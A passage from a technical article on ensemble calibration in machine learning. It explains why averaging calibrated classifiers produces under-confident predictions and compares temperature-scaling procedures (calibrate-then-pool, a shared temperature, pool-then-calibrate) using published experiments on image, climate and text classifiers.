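The ensemble's accuracy can even fall below the mean accuracy of its members. Suppose that three members again state 0.8 and are each right 80% of the time, but exactly two of them are wrong on 30% of the inputs and none is wrong on the rest. The average is then right on 70% of the inputs. Its average confidence is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74, so it is over-confident overall. The account is −0.10 + 0 + 0.06 = −0.04. The ensemble is nevertheless under-confident by the DC score, which is −0.048, because that score gives more weight to the unanimous predictions, which are always right.

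Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, give a condition that rules out such cases for majority votes. A majority vote makes the same choices as the average when there are two classes and all members state the same confidence, as in these examples. Let W be the share of members that are wrong about an input. The condition, which they call competence, is that for every t between 0 and ½,

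$$P\bigl(t \le W < \tfrac12\bigr) \;\ge\; P\bigl(\tfrac12 \le W \le 1-t\bigr)$$

Theisen and colleagues prove that the vote is at least as accurate as the members are on average if, roughly, a majority for the correct class is at least as common as an equally narrow majority against it. The three independent signals meet this condition, but the three members with coinciding errors do not. The condition held in the trained ensembles that Theisen and colleagues checked, so accuracy losses of this kind are probably rare in practice.

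The accuracy gain also has an upper limit. When all the members choose the same class, their average chooses it too. *Ensembling Tabular Foundation Models* (Tanna, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses this to show that the ensemble's accuracy cannot differ from a member's by more than the share of inputs on which the members choose different classes. Averaging also lowers confidence only on those inputs, so if the members always choose the same class, the ensemble's overall gap equals the members' own gap.

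### What the propositions leave open

Wu and Gales's inequality also holds within any group of inputs, for instance all those on which the ensemble has a confidence of 0.8. But the members' calibration may not hold within that group, because the group depends on the ensemble's confidence and not on theirs. The three-signal example shows the problem:

| | Share of cases | Members' mean confidence | Members' mean accuracy | Ensemble's confidence | Ensemble's accuracy |
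|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 52% | 0.80 | 0.985 | 0.80 | 0.985 |
| Two against one | 48% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| All cases | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.704 | 0.896 |

The members are under-confident when they agree and over-confident when they disagree. Proposition 1 concerns the whole dataset because these errors cancel only when all the data is included.

Proposition 3 covers a case in which the groups do coincide. If all the members are calibrated and assign the same probabilities to the same inputs, the ensemble is also calibrated. Wu and Gales call this case trivial because members that match at every probability level and for every class make identical predictions.

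Proposition 2 concerns the probabilities of all the classes, not only the chosen one. If every member's average probability for each class over the dataset equals the frequency of that class, the ensemble's does too, because averaging equal numbers leaves them unchanged. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) calls this property global balance and notes that it is strictly weaker than calibration. In the two-signal example, the ensemble's average probability for the event is 0.5, which is correct, but the ensemble is under-confident whenever its members agree.

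Wu and Gales also demonstrate the difference on artificial data with a million inputs, four classes and ten members. For each member, they pair the inputs at random and give both inputs in a pair the mean of their true probabilities, which makes every member calibrated. Each member's prediction for an input is therefore the average of that input's true probabilities and those of a random partner. Across ten members, the partners' probabilities average out to roughly ¼ for each class, so a class with a true probability of 0.7 gets about 0.35 + 0.125 = 0.475. Over all classes, the ensemble's probabilities are off by 0.07 on average. When they widen the bins until one bin covers every probability, this error falls to zero, as Proposition 2 implies, but the top-label error does not.

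According to Proposition 4, when there are more than two classes, an ensemble may not be globally top-label calibrated even if all its members are. The proof relies on the fact that top-label calibration does not constrain how a member divides the remaining probability among the classes it does not choose. Suppose one member gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The average chooses the first class with a confidence of 0.45. If the second member gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 instead, its choice and confidence stay the same, but the ensemble's confidence rises to 0.50. The ensemble's accuracy does not change, so at most one of the two versions can be calibrated. The two-signal example shows that the guarantee also fails for two classes.

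Wu and Gales describe calibration over the whole dataset as a minimum requirement, but an ensemble can meet it and still be badly miscalibrated at particular confidence levels. In the earlier rare-disease example, all three parts of the account are zero, yet the ensemble is far too confident about patients with two positive tests. Wu and Gales also write that "the final theoretical answer is still absent" on whether members should be calibrated.

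The theorems on linear pools show that an average of distinct calibrated members is never fully calibrated. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado add that the error depends only on the average if all inputs with the same average have the same true chance of the event, given all the members' probabilities. In their example, two calibrated members each give 0.25 or 0.75, and all four combinations are equally common. The event never happens when both give 0.25, always happens when both give 0.75, and happens half of the time otherwise. Replacing averages of 0.25 and 0.75 with 0 and 1 would correct the ensemble completely. When inputs with the same average have different true chances, a correction that uses only the average still gives them the same probability.

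## How large the effect is in trained classifiers

Theory predicts the direction of the error, but its size depends on how much real networks differ from one another. An average of nearly calibrated networks had an ECE of 13% in one experiment on images and about 1% in a recent experiment on text.

### Nearly calibrated networks on CIFAR-100

Rahaman and Thiery trained residual networks, a common design for image classifiers, on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100. They averaged the networks' predictions both without adjustment and after fitting a separate temperature to each network. They also tried pool-then-calibrate, which fits a single temperature to the averaged predictions.

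| | ECE | Accuracy | Brier | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, unscaled | 9.8% | 70.8% | 0.411 | 1.17 |
| Their ensemble | 5.9% | 78.4% | 0.308 | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each temperature-scaled | 2.1% | 70.8% | 0.396 | 1.07 |
| Their ensemble | 13.2% | 78.4% | 0.331 | 0.859 |
| Pool-then-calibrate | 3.4% | 78.4% | 0.303 | 0.770 |

Without temperature scaling, averaging the networks' predictions lowered the ECE from 9.8% to 5.9%. Results like this gave ensembles their reputation for good calibration. Temperature scaling lowered the single networks' ECE to 2.1%, but averaging their scaled predictions raised it to 13.2%, above the 9.8% of the unscaled networks.

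The average of scaled networks still forecast better than a typical scaled network, with an NLL of 0.859 against 1.07. But pooling the networks before calibrating gave an NLL of 0.770, so under-confidence removed about 30% of the available improvement.

The 13.2% can be split into the three parts described in the previous section. If the ensemble was under-confident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 65%, which is 13.2 points below its accuracy. The ensemble's accuracy gain over its members accounts for 7.6 of those points. The other 5.6 come from disagreement and from the members' own gap between accuracy and confidence, which cannot exceed their ECE of 2.1% in either direction. Disagreement therefore lowered confidence by between 3.5 and 7.7 points.

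Under-confidence must account for at least 1.85 points of the unscaled ensemble's 5.9% ECE, so the error is not all over-confidence left over from the networks. The networks' average confidence was at most 70.8 + 9.8 = 80.6%, because the overall gap between confidence and accuracy is never larger than the ECE. An ensemble's average confidence cannot exceed that of its members, and this ensemble was right 78.4% of the time, so its overall over-confidence was at most 2.2 points. The ECE adds over-confidence and under-confidence together, while the overall gap is the difference between them, so under-confidence contributed at least (5.9 − 2.2)/2 = 1.85 points.

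It probably accounts for most of them, because Rahaman and Thiery report that the best temperature was below 1 in all their experiments. In that case, averaging turned almost 10 points of over-confidence into about 6 points of under-confidence, and the ECE improved.

### Small training sets and mixup

Most of Rahaman and Thiery's other experiments used 30 networks, few training images and mixup. Mixup trains a network on blended pictures, such as 60% of a cat picture combined with 40% of a dog picture, with "0.6 cat, 0.4 dog" as the target answer. Networks trained this way also spread their probabilities across classes on ordinary pictures, where higher confidence would be justified.

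For a single network, this can be a good trade. With 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10, mixup raised accuracy from 63.7% to 66.5% and cut the ECE from 20.7% to about 7%. Averaging then undid much of the improvement in ECE:

| Training images | Accuracy, one network | Accuracy, ensemble | ECE, one network | ECE, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 66.5% | 70.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 5,000 | 46.8% | 55.3% | 5.4% | 17.8% |
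| Imagenette (photographs in ten classes), 1,000 | 78.7% | 80.9% | 14.5% | 18.2% |
| Diabetic retinopathy (eye scans), 5,000 | 61.3% | 64.4% | 3.0% | 4.9% |

NLL and the Brier score improved in all four cases, so anyone who chose by ECE alone would have kept the worse forecaster.

The eye scans differ from the rest. At least some of those networks' error must have been over-confidence, which partly offset the effect of averaging. If the networks had been under-confident at every level, their 3.0-point gap and the 3.1-point accuracy gain would have given the ensemble a gap of at least 6.1 points, but its ECE was only 4.9%.

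Rahaman and Thiery also varied the number of networks in the CIFAR-10 experiment:

| Networks | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.31% | 0.464 |
| 4 | 12.37% | 0.440 |
| 8 | 13.44% | 0.435 |
| 15 | 13.87% | 0.432 |

Most of the loss of calibration comes with the first few networks, as it did for the DC score in the two-signal example. By the factor 1 − 1/M from that example, four members should cause 80% of the loss that fifteen cause, and eight should cause 94%. The ECE is a different measure, but it rose at almost the same pace, with 77% of the increase reached at four networks and 93% at eight. Keeping an ensemble small is therefore a poor way to avoid under-confidence, unless it has only two or three members.

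The effect also appears when all the members come from one training run. MC-dropout runs one network many times, with different randomly chosen units switched off, and averages the predictions. SWAG draws many sets of weights from a distribution fitted to the weights a network passes through late in training. Rahaman and Thiery tested both with mixup on the full CIFAR training sets. On CIFAR-100, averaging raised the ECE from 3.3% to 5.5% for SWAG and from 4.9% to about 9% for MC-dropout. On CIFAR-10, it raised the ECE by about one percentage point for each method.

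### Four architectures, four results

Wu and Gales trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-100: LeNet, a small design from 1998, and three much deeper ones, DenseNet-100, DenseNet-121 and a Wide ResNet. They used 45,000 images for training, kept 5,000 for fitting temperatures, and built an ensemble of ten networks from each design. Before any correction, the results were:

| Design | Accuracy, one network | Accuracy, ensemble | ECE, one network | ECE, ensemble |
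|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 42.1% | 49.2% | 2.9% | 11.6% |
| DenseNet-100 | 76.0% | 81.3% | 11.7% | 2.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.9% | 82.7% | 9.4% | 1.6% |
| Wide ResNet | 80.1% | 83.5% | 4.8% | 3.2% |

Averaging made LeNet's ECE four times as large and cut DenseNet-121's to a sixth of its original value. In both cases, averaging lowered confidence and raised accuracy. LeNet was already close to calibration, so these changes left its ensemble badly under-confident. The DenseNets were strongly over-confident, and the same changes happened to correct about the right amount of it.

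Temperature scaling made almost no difference to the DenseNet-121 ensemble. Its ECE was 1.58% without scaling and between 1.56% and 1.71% with the three kinds that Wu and Gales tried, with margins of error of about 0.2 points. But averaging had a large effect on this ensemble too. The ensemble's confidence differed from its accuracy by at most 1.6 points. If the single networks were over-confident at every level, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 9.4 points, and averaging lowered confidence relative to accuracy by 8 to 11 points. The same calculation gives 9 to 14 points for LeNet.

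Wu and Gales varied the temperature of the ensemble members and measured the ECE of the members and of their average. The best temperature for the average was consistently lower than the best temperature for the members. When the members used their own best temperature, the LeNet, DenseNet and ResNet ensembles were all under-confident, with reliability curves above the diagonal. The DenseNet ensembles were therefore well calibrated only when their members were miscalibrated.

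Wu and Gales also combined the four ensembles after fitting a temperature to each. Averaging the three deep ensembles with equal weights gave an accuracy of 83.6% and an ECE of 1.9%. Adding the LeNet ensemble, again with equal weights, barely changed the accuracy (83.3%) but raised the ECE to 12.2%. The LeNet ensemble is right only about half of the time and gives correspondingly low probabilities, which lower the confidence of the average without changing many of its predictions.

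Here, too, the accuracy gain explains most of the calibration error. The four models had a mean accuracy of 74.2%, and combining them added 9.1 points, compared with 1.1 points for the three deep designs. When Wu and Gales chose the weights to maximize likelihood, LeNet got a weight of only 2%, and the ECE was 2.2%.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

These image classifiers are now old. Later experiments with other data and designs confirm the direction of the effect, though not all of them find large errors.

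The El Niño forecasts by McAfee and Barnes are a useful check because the test data were plentiful. Their networks predicted which of four equally common intervals an El Niño index would fall into. The test data came from 25 simulated climates that the networks had not seen, each covering 1850 to 1949, and included about 30,000 starting months with 24 monthly forecasts each. McAfee and Barnes trained three ensembles on periods of different lengths. All three were under-confident, though McAfee and Barnes still described them as well calibrated in absolute terms. Using a separate temperature for each lead time brought the ensembles' ECE back within the range of their members'.

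*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) reports that temperature scaling improved the calibration of single Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 but worsened the calibration of their ensemble.

The effect also occurs in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) trained twelve classifiers to label Reddit posts as anxiety, depression, schizophrenia or suicidal ideation. They used four families of small pre-trained language models, with three training runs per family. The labels came from existing public collections and were not medical diagnoses.

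All twelve were over-confident at first and needed temperatures between 1.32 and 1.52. After that correction, each had an ECE of about 1% or less on 22,380 test posts. Boulila and colleagues then averaged them in several combinations and fitted a second temperature to each average:

| Ensemble | Best temperature for the average | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three from the RoBERTa-base family | 0.94 | 0.76% | 0.70% |
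| Three from the MentalRoBERTa family | 0.95 | 0.51% | 0.34% |
| Three from different families | 0.89 | 0.63% | 0.33% |
| All twelve | 0.83 | 1.20% | 0.28% |

Every temperature is below 1, so every average was under-confident. The mixed group of three needed a stronger correction than either single-family group, as expected if models with different designs and pre-training disagree more. Boulila and colleagues repeated the selection and fitting on five different splits of their validation data, and the best temperature was below 1 each time.

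But the errors are far smaller than those on CIFAR-100. The mixed group of three was right on 94.1% of posts, and its members on 93.5% on average. With an accuracy gain of only 0.6 points, the group could become only slightly under-confident. Correcting this improved the NLL by less than 1% and left the Brier score unchanged to four decimal places.

Ensembles of large language models that answer questions may need a much larger correction. In the previous section's voting experiment, five models together scored 12.6 points higher than their average member, about twenty times the gain from combining these three text classifiers.

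### Where the effect is small or hard to see

The effect is small on easy tasks, because accurate members mostly choose the same class. On CIFAR-10, Wu and Gales's deep networks were each right about 95% of the time, and averaging raised this to a little over 96%. The ensembles had an ECE of 0.55% to 0.69% before any correction, and scaling each member before averaging changed it by less than 0.1 points. LeNet was right on only 75% of the same images. Its ensemble gained almost five points in accuracy, and its ECE rose from 2.1% to 9.2%, so the dataset alone does not determine the size of the effect.

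Over-confident members can hide the effect completely, as DenseNet-121 did. The effect can also disappear when the data change. When Boulila and colleagues applied their models, without retraining, to posts from another collection, every model and ensemble was over-confident. The ensembles had ECEs of 6.6% and 5.3%, compared with 7.0% to 10.5% for the single models. Averaging helped on those posts by lowering confidence, and raising it again would have made calibration worse.

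The members' over-confidence depends heavily on how they were trained. Wang, Kondratyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of Committees*, found that their image classifiers were often slightly under-confident, which they had not expected of deep networks. They suspected the cause was label smoothing, which sets the training target for the correct class a little below 1. Members like these have no over-confidence to offset the loss of confidence from averaging.

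Wang and colleagues also tried calibrating their models before combining them and saw little change in the ensembles' performance. They judged ensembles mainly by accuracy and the computation required, so this result does not show that the ensembles were calibrated. They averaged logits instead of probabilities, so the results on linear pools do not directly apply.

Finally, a small test set can produce an ECE as large as the effect itself. Take a perfectly calibrated classifier whose predictions all have a confidence close to 80%, and divide 1,000 of them into ten equal bins. With 100 predictions per bin, the observed accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of

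$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04$$

The average absolute deviation is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, so this classifier would have an expected ECE of about 3.2% even though it is perfectly calibrated. With 10,000 predictions, its expected ECE falls to about 1%.

The 13.2% on CIFAR-100, with its 10,000 test images, is far above this level of noise. The changes of less than 0.1 points in Wu and Gales's deep ensembles on CIFAR-10 are well within it, and the differences among the text classifiers are close to the limit even with more than 22,000 posts. For the mixed group of three, Boulila and colleagues estimated that the correction lowered the ECE by 0.02 to 0.58 percentage points. The ECE fell in all seven ways they computed it, which used different numbers and kinds of bins and, in one case, no bins. The fitted temperatures are firmer evidence than any single ECE because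 they come from the NLL, which needs no bins, and they show whether the predictions are over- or under-confident.

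## One temperature for the ensemble, before or after averaging

An average of calibrated members is under-confident, so it needs a temperature below 1. One can divide the members' logits by that temperature before averaging, or apply it to the average afterwards. In most experiments, this choice matters less than whether one fits the temperature to the members' errors or to the ensemble's.

### Three procedures

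All three procedures start with trained networks, which stay fixed, and held-out validation examples. We write $z^{(m)}$ for the logits of member $m$.

Calibrate-then-pool treats each member as if it worked alone and applies ordinary temperature scaling to it, with a temperature $T_m$ of its own. The ensemble's prediction is the mean of the corrected probabilities:

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z^{(m)}}{T_m}\right)$$

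With a shared temperature, every member gets the same T, and the search looks at the ensemble. One takes a candidate T, divides all the members' logits by it, averages the resulting probabilities and computes the NLL of the average. The best T is the one for which this NLL is lowest:

$$\bar p(T) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z^{(m)}}{T}\right)$$

Pool-then-calibrate leaves the members as they are. One averages their original probabilities once and then searches for the T that gives the lowest NLL to

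$$p_k(T) = \frac{\bar p_k^{\,1/T}}{\sum_j \bar p_j^{\,1/T}}$$

These searches are quick because each network has to process each validation example only once. Rahaman and Thiery tried 100 temperatures between 0.01 and 10, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. To avoid needing validation examples, they also tried fitting the temperature on the training images, including differently distorted versions of them, but this did not give satisfactory calibration.

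### Over-confident members on purpose

In the earlier example with two independent signals, each member gives 0.8 or 0.2 and is already calibrated, so calibrate-then-pool fits a temperature of 1 to both members and changes nothing. When both members give 0.8, the ensemble still gives 0.8, although the true chance is 0.94.

The other two procedures both give T = 1/2, which squares the odds. A probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, becomes odds of 16 to 1, or 0.94. When the members disagree, one at 0.8 and the other at 0.2, the ensemble gives the correct 0.5 in either order. Applying the temperature first gives 0.94 and 0.06, which average to 0.5. Averaging first gives 0.5, which stays the same at any temperature.

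The shared temperature makes each member badly over-confident on its own, since it now gives 0.94 but is still right only 80% of the time. Each member's NLL rises from 0.500 to 0.615, while the ensemble's falls from 0.429 to 0.374. The members' over-confidence is intended, because it offsets the confidence lost in averaging and the ensemble's users see only the average. Anyone who also shows the members' separate predictions should use each member's own temperature for them.

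Rahaman and Thiery plotted the same pattern for real image classifiers. When each network had its own temperature, the networks were close to calibrated, but the average of their predictions was under-confident. The average was nearly calibrated when the networks shared one temperature, which left them slightly over-confident individually.

### Where the order matters

The two orders agree in this example because there are only two members and both are always equally confident. In other ensembles, the two orders can lead to different predictions. Suppose three members give an event probabilities of 0.9, 0.35 and 0.35. The average is 0.533, so the ensemble predicts the event. A shared temperature of 1/2 turns the three probabilities into 0.988, 0.225 and 0.225, whose average is 0.479, so the ensemble no longer predicts the event. Applying T = 1/2 to the average instead raises it from 0.533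 to 0.566. Scaling after averaging never changes the prediction, because it keeps the classes in the same order.

The flip happens because a low temperature pushes every member's probabilities towards 0 or 1. The confident member was already near 1, so its probability can barely change, while those of the two less confident members can still change a lot. As T approaches zero, each member puts all its probability on one class, and the average becomes a majority vote.

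In practice, few inputs are close enough to the border for this to matter. When Wu and Gales applied temperatures before averaging in ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-100, accuracy changed by at most 0.04 percentage points.

A bigger drawback of the shared temperature is that it limits confidence when the members disagree. When three independent 80% signals split two to one, the true chance of the majority's answer is 0.8. Suppose a shared temperature moves the members' 0.8 to some higher value q. The average is then

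$$\frac{q + q + (1-q)}{3} = \frac{1+q}{3}$$

which stays below 2/3 however low the temperature is. Pool-then-calibrate has no such ceiling. It starts from the average of 0.6 and can raise it as far as the validation data require. With the temperatures that minimize the NLL in this example, the procedures give:

| | All three agree | Two against one | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of the majority's answer | 0.985 | 0.80 | 0.282 |
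| Calibrate-then-pool, T = 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.411 |
| Shared temperature, T ≈ 0.32 | 0.987 | 0.66 | 0.304 |
| Pool-then-calibrate, T ≈ 0.31 | 0.988 | 0.79 | 0.282 |

Calibrating after pooling works almost perfectly here. Correcting 0.8 to 0.985 requires a temperature of 0.33, and correcting 0.6 to 0.8 requires 0.29, so the single fitted temperature falls between them and corrects neither exactly.

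### Averaging logits

Averaging the members' logits instead of their probabilities gets both cases exactly right. For an event with two outcomes, the logit can be taken as the logarithm of the odds, so each member contributes log 4 or −log 4. When the members split two to one, the mean is (log 4)/3, and dividing it by T = 1/3 gives log 4, or a probability of 0.8. When all three agree, the mean is log 4, and dividing by 1/3 gives 3 log 4, which corresponds to odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of 0.985. Dividing the logits by T before averaging gives the same result as dividing afterward.

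With M members, T = 1/M turns the mean of the logits into their sum. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, prove for two models when adding logits is correct. Let r and s be the two models' outputs for an input and y a class. If the outputs are independent of each other among inputs of the same class, Bayes' rule gives

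$$P(y \mid r, s) \;\propto\; P(r \mid y)\,P(s \mid y)\,P(y) \;\propto\; \frac{P(y \mid r)\,P(y \mid s)}{P(y)}$$

If both models are also calibrated for all classes, not only the top one, $P(y \mid r)$ and $P(y \mid s)$ are the probabilities they output. Multiplying probabilities means adding logits. If all classes are equally common, the remaining factor, $P(y)$, is the same for every class and drops out.

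Each assumption affects the result. In the earlier rare-disease example, 10% of patients are ill, and two tests with independent errors each give a 0.3 probability of illness. Adding the logits without accounting for the disease's rarity gives a combined probability of 0.155. Dividing by P(y), as in the formula, gives the correct value of 0.62.

Independence is the least realistic assumption for a deep ensemble, because its members learn from the same data and tend to make the same mistakes. In the earlier example with partly overlapping signals, the true chance when both members give 0.8 is 0.86, so the right temperature for the mean logit is 0.77, not the 1/2 that independence would imply. For ten networks with similar errors, T = 1/10 would make the ensemble severely over-confident, so the temperature has to be fitted on validation data here too.

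Kumar and colleagues average probabilities in their experiments, although their proof concerns logits. They found averaging probabilities somewhat more reliable on data that differ from the training data. This may be because a single member with an extreme logit can outweigh all the others in a mean of logits, while each member contributes at most 1/M to a mean of M probabilities.

### Tests on trained networks

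Rahaman and Thiery compared averaging without correction, calibrate-then-pool, a shared temperature, and pool-then-calibrate. They used their small-data mixup ensembles from the previous section and set aside some of the labelled images for validation. To see how much the choice of validation images mattered, they repeated the fitting with 50 different validation sets.

Plain averaging was not competitive on most measures. Calibrate-then-pool was worse than the last two options, which performed about equally well. The paper recommends pool-then-calibrate because it is slightly simpler. Replacing the mean with a median, or with a mean that leaves out extreme predictions, did not consistently improve the results.

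| Images | ECE, plain average | ECE, pool-then-calibrate | NLL, plain average | NLL, pool-then-calibrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13.9% | 4.9% | 0.961 | 0.916 |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.8% | 2.1% | 1.911 | 1.787 |
| Imagenette | 18.2% | 3.5% | 0.753 | 0.638 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 4.9% | 2.9% | 0.641 | 0.637 |

The ECE on CIFAR-10 depended heavily on the validation set, which had only 50 images, and varied with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The correction also stopped calibration from getting worse as the ensemble grew. From four to fifteen networks, the ECE on CIFAR-10 stayed near 3% while the Brier score kept improving. Pool-then-calibrate also works without mixup. In the earlier experiment on all of CIFAR-100, its ECE was 3.4%, compared with 13.2% for calibrate-then-pool.

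Fredsgaard and Schmidt tested calibrate-then-pool and a shared temperature on more varied data. They used four Wide ResNets for CIFAR-10, four small networks that classify graphs into two classes, eight networks that predict the type of forest from map data, and eight that sort news articles into four topics. The table shows the ECE when they set aside 5% of the training data for fitting temperatures:

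| Data | One member: unscaled | Own temperature | Shared temperature | Ensemble: unscaled | Own temperatures | Shared temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Graphs | 3.9% | 5.0% | 4.6% | 2.8% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Forest types | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| News | 3.8% | 1.6% | 3.5% | 2.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the members are best calibrated with their own temperatures and worst with the shared one, and the reverse is true of the ensemble. The effect of calibrate-then-pool is clearest on the news classifiers, where it more than halved the members' ECE but doubled the ensemble's and raised the ensemble's NLL from 0.235 to 0.242.

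The shared temperature was never worse than calibrate-then-pool in this table, but it was not always better than leaving the ensemble unscaled. Fredsgaard and Schmidt list the news classifiers among the cases where it improved calibration, yet their figures show hardly any difference from the unscaled ensemble for validation sets of 1% or more. The unscaled average happened to be roughly calibrated because the members' over-confidence offset the drop in confidence from averaging.

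For the graph networks, the shared temperature raised the ensemble's ECE from 2.8% to 3.9%, probably because there was little miscalibration to correct and only 164 graphs for fitting the temperature. The test set had 822 graphs. By the calculation at the end of the previous section, a perfectly calibrated classifier whose predictions all had a confidence near 80% would have an ECE of about 3.5% on a test set of that size. The harm was small, since the NLL hardly moved (0.440 without scaling and 0.443 with it). With 658 validation graphs, scaling still raised the ECE, from 3.9% to 4.8%, though the NLL improved slightly. Scaling clearly helped only when half of the data went to validation. The networks had then trained on so few graphs that the unscaled ensemble had an ECE of 8.6%, and the shared temperature lowered it to 4.1%.

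Fitting the temperature on a very small validation set can make an accurate classifier much worse. With 50 validation images from CIFAR-10, the shared temperature gave the ensemble an average NLL of 0.54, and with 100 images it gave 1.05, compared with 0.13 without scaling. Results varied widely between runs, so a few very bad temperatures probably caused most of the increase. An ensemble that is right 96% of the time has about a one-in-eight chance of classifying all 50 images correctly. If every member gets all of them right, each reduction in T lowers the validation NLL, so the search pushes T towards zero. A single confident mistake on the test images then raises the test NLL enormously.

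Fredsgaard and Schmidt also compared the shared temperature with pool-then-calibrate, using one training run per dataset. The two methods had nearly identical best temperatures, NLL and ECE. The ceiling of 2/3 in the three-signal example therefore seems to matter little for networks of the same design trained on the same data. Their members agree on most inputs, and when they disagree, the majority is less reliable than it would be with independent signals.

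### What "pre" means in Wu and Gales's results

Wu and Gales report corrections "pre" and "post" combination, and it is easy to take "pre" for calibrate-then-pool. It does give each of the ten networks a temperature of its own before averaging. But they chose those ten temperatures together, to minimize the ECE of the ensemble on the validation images. It is thus a shared temperature with more freedom. The results on CIFAR-100 were:

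| Design | ECE, no correction | Ten temperatures before averaging | One temperature after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 11.6% | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| DenseNet-100 | 2.5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Wide ResNet | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.8% |

The table shows that ten temperatures are no better than one if the members are of the same kind. The middle column should not be read as evidence that calibrating the members first works nearly as well as correcting the average, because members at their own best temperature gave under-confident ensembles in the previous section.

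It also shows that fitting the temperature to the ECE can make the probabilities worse overall. For DenseNet-100, one temperature after averaging lowered the ECE but raised the NLL from 0.670 to 0.685. A temperature fitted to the NLL cannot raise the NLL on the validation data, since T = 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, is always an option.

### When the members are of different kinds

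Calibrating members first is still useful for combining models whose confidence means different things. Kumar and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers trained for the same task, using image, text or satellite data. One was a standard model, which learns any clue that helps on its training data. For example, a standard model that has seen only black bears and sloth bears may look for a shaggy mane, which doesn't help with polar bears. The other was a robust model, trained in a way that discourages the use of clues likely to fail on other kinds of data. Robust models usually do better than standard models on new kinds of data, but worse on data like the training data.

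If one of the two models is more over-confident than the other, it has too much influence on the average. Suppose the standard model gives class A a probability of 0.99 but is right in only 80% of such cases, while the robust model gives class B a probability of 0.9 and is right in 90% of such cases. The average for A is (0.99 + 0.10)/2 = 0.545, so the ensemble chooses A. If we first use a temperature of 3.3 to lower the standard model's probability to 0.80, the average for A is 0.45 and the ensemble chooses B.

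Neither of the other two procedures can fix this. Pool-then-calibrate never changes a prediction. A shared temperature scales both models' logits by the same factor, so the standard model's logit is still the larger one and determines the outcome.

Kumar and colleagues chose each model's temperature by binary search, so that its average confidence on validation data equalled its accuracy. The validation data were all of the original kind. They then averaged the two models' probabilities. Over eleven naturally occurring shifts, such as from farmland in Iowa, Missouri and Illinois to farmland in Indiana and Kentucky, the mean accuracies were:

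| | Original kind of data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust model | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Average after calibrating each | 90.3% | 74.5% |

With three more datasets with artificial shifts included, the calibrated pair reached 90.0% accuracy on the original kind of data and 74.7% on shifted data. Averaging the same models without calibrating them gave 89.4% and 73.1%. Choosing the weights by accuracy on the validation data gave only 72.1% on shifted data. On the three artificial shifts, where a clue pointed to the wrong class, the robust model alone did better than the pair.

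These gains are in accuracy, and they don't conflict with the case against calibrate-then-pool. Kumar and colleagues note that calibrating members does not help when they differ mainly in their random starting weights. Calibrating them also doesn't make the average calibrated. Kumar and colleagues choose temperatures so that each model's average confidence equals its accuracy, which is the premise of Wu and Gales's inequality. On the original kind of data, the average was about 2.5 points more accurate than the two models' mean. If the match between confidence and accuracy carried over from validation to test data, the average was under-confident by at least that much.

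So if the probabilities matter as well as the predictions, an ensemble of dissimilar models may need a temperature for each model, which determines its influence on the average, and another for the average itself. But the final temperature should not be trusted on shifted data. On such data, the calibrated standard and robust models had ECEs of 11.3% and 6.8%. If these errors were over-confidence, as is common after a shift, raising the average's confidence could worsen its calibration.

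Wu and Gales tried one and two corrections when they combined their four designs. Each component was itself an ensemble of ten networks, and all components had equal weights:

| Components | Temperature for each component | ECE before the final temperature | ECE after | NLL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three deep designs | No | 3.3% | 1.3% | 0.577 |
| Three deep designs | Yes | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0.578 |
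| The same and LeNet | No | 15.5% | 2.0% | 0.604 |
| The same and LeNet | Yes | 12.2% | 2.2% | 0.626 |

The final temperature produced nearly all of the improvement. Calibrating the components first made almost no difference for the three deep designs, which were similar in accuracy and close to calibrated. When LeNet was included, it made the final result worse. The LeNet ensemble was very under-confident, so calibrating it raised its confidence and gave the weakest component more influence. Calibration puts the components' probabilities on a common scale, but it does not reduce a weak component's weight in the average. With weights chosen by likelihood, which nearly exclude LeNet, the NLL after the final temperature was about 0.570 whether or not the components were calibrated first.

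### A more flexible final step

A temperature can only push probabilities towards one half or away from it, so it cannot correct the average in the rare-disease example. Patients with two positive tests get an average prediction of 0.30, but their true chance of disease is 0.62, and a temperature below 1 would lower the 0.30 further.

Gneiting and Ranjan discuss an alternative for such cases, the beta-transformed linear pool, which they had introduced for yes-or-no events in 2010. It passes the average through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1:

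$$p = H_{\alpha,\beta}(\bar p)$$

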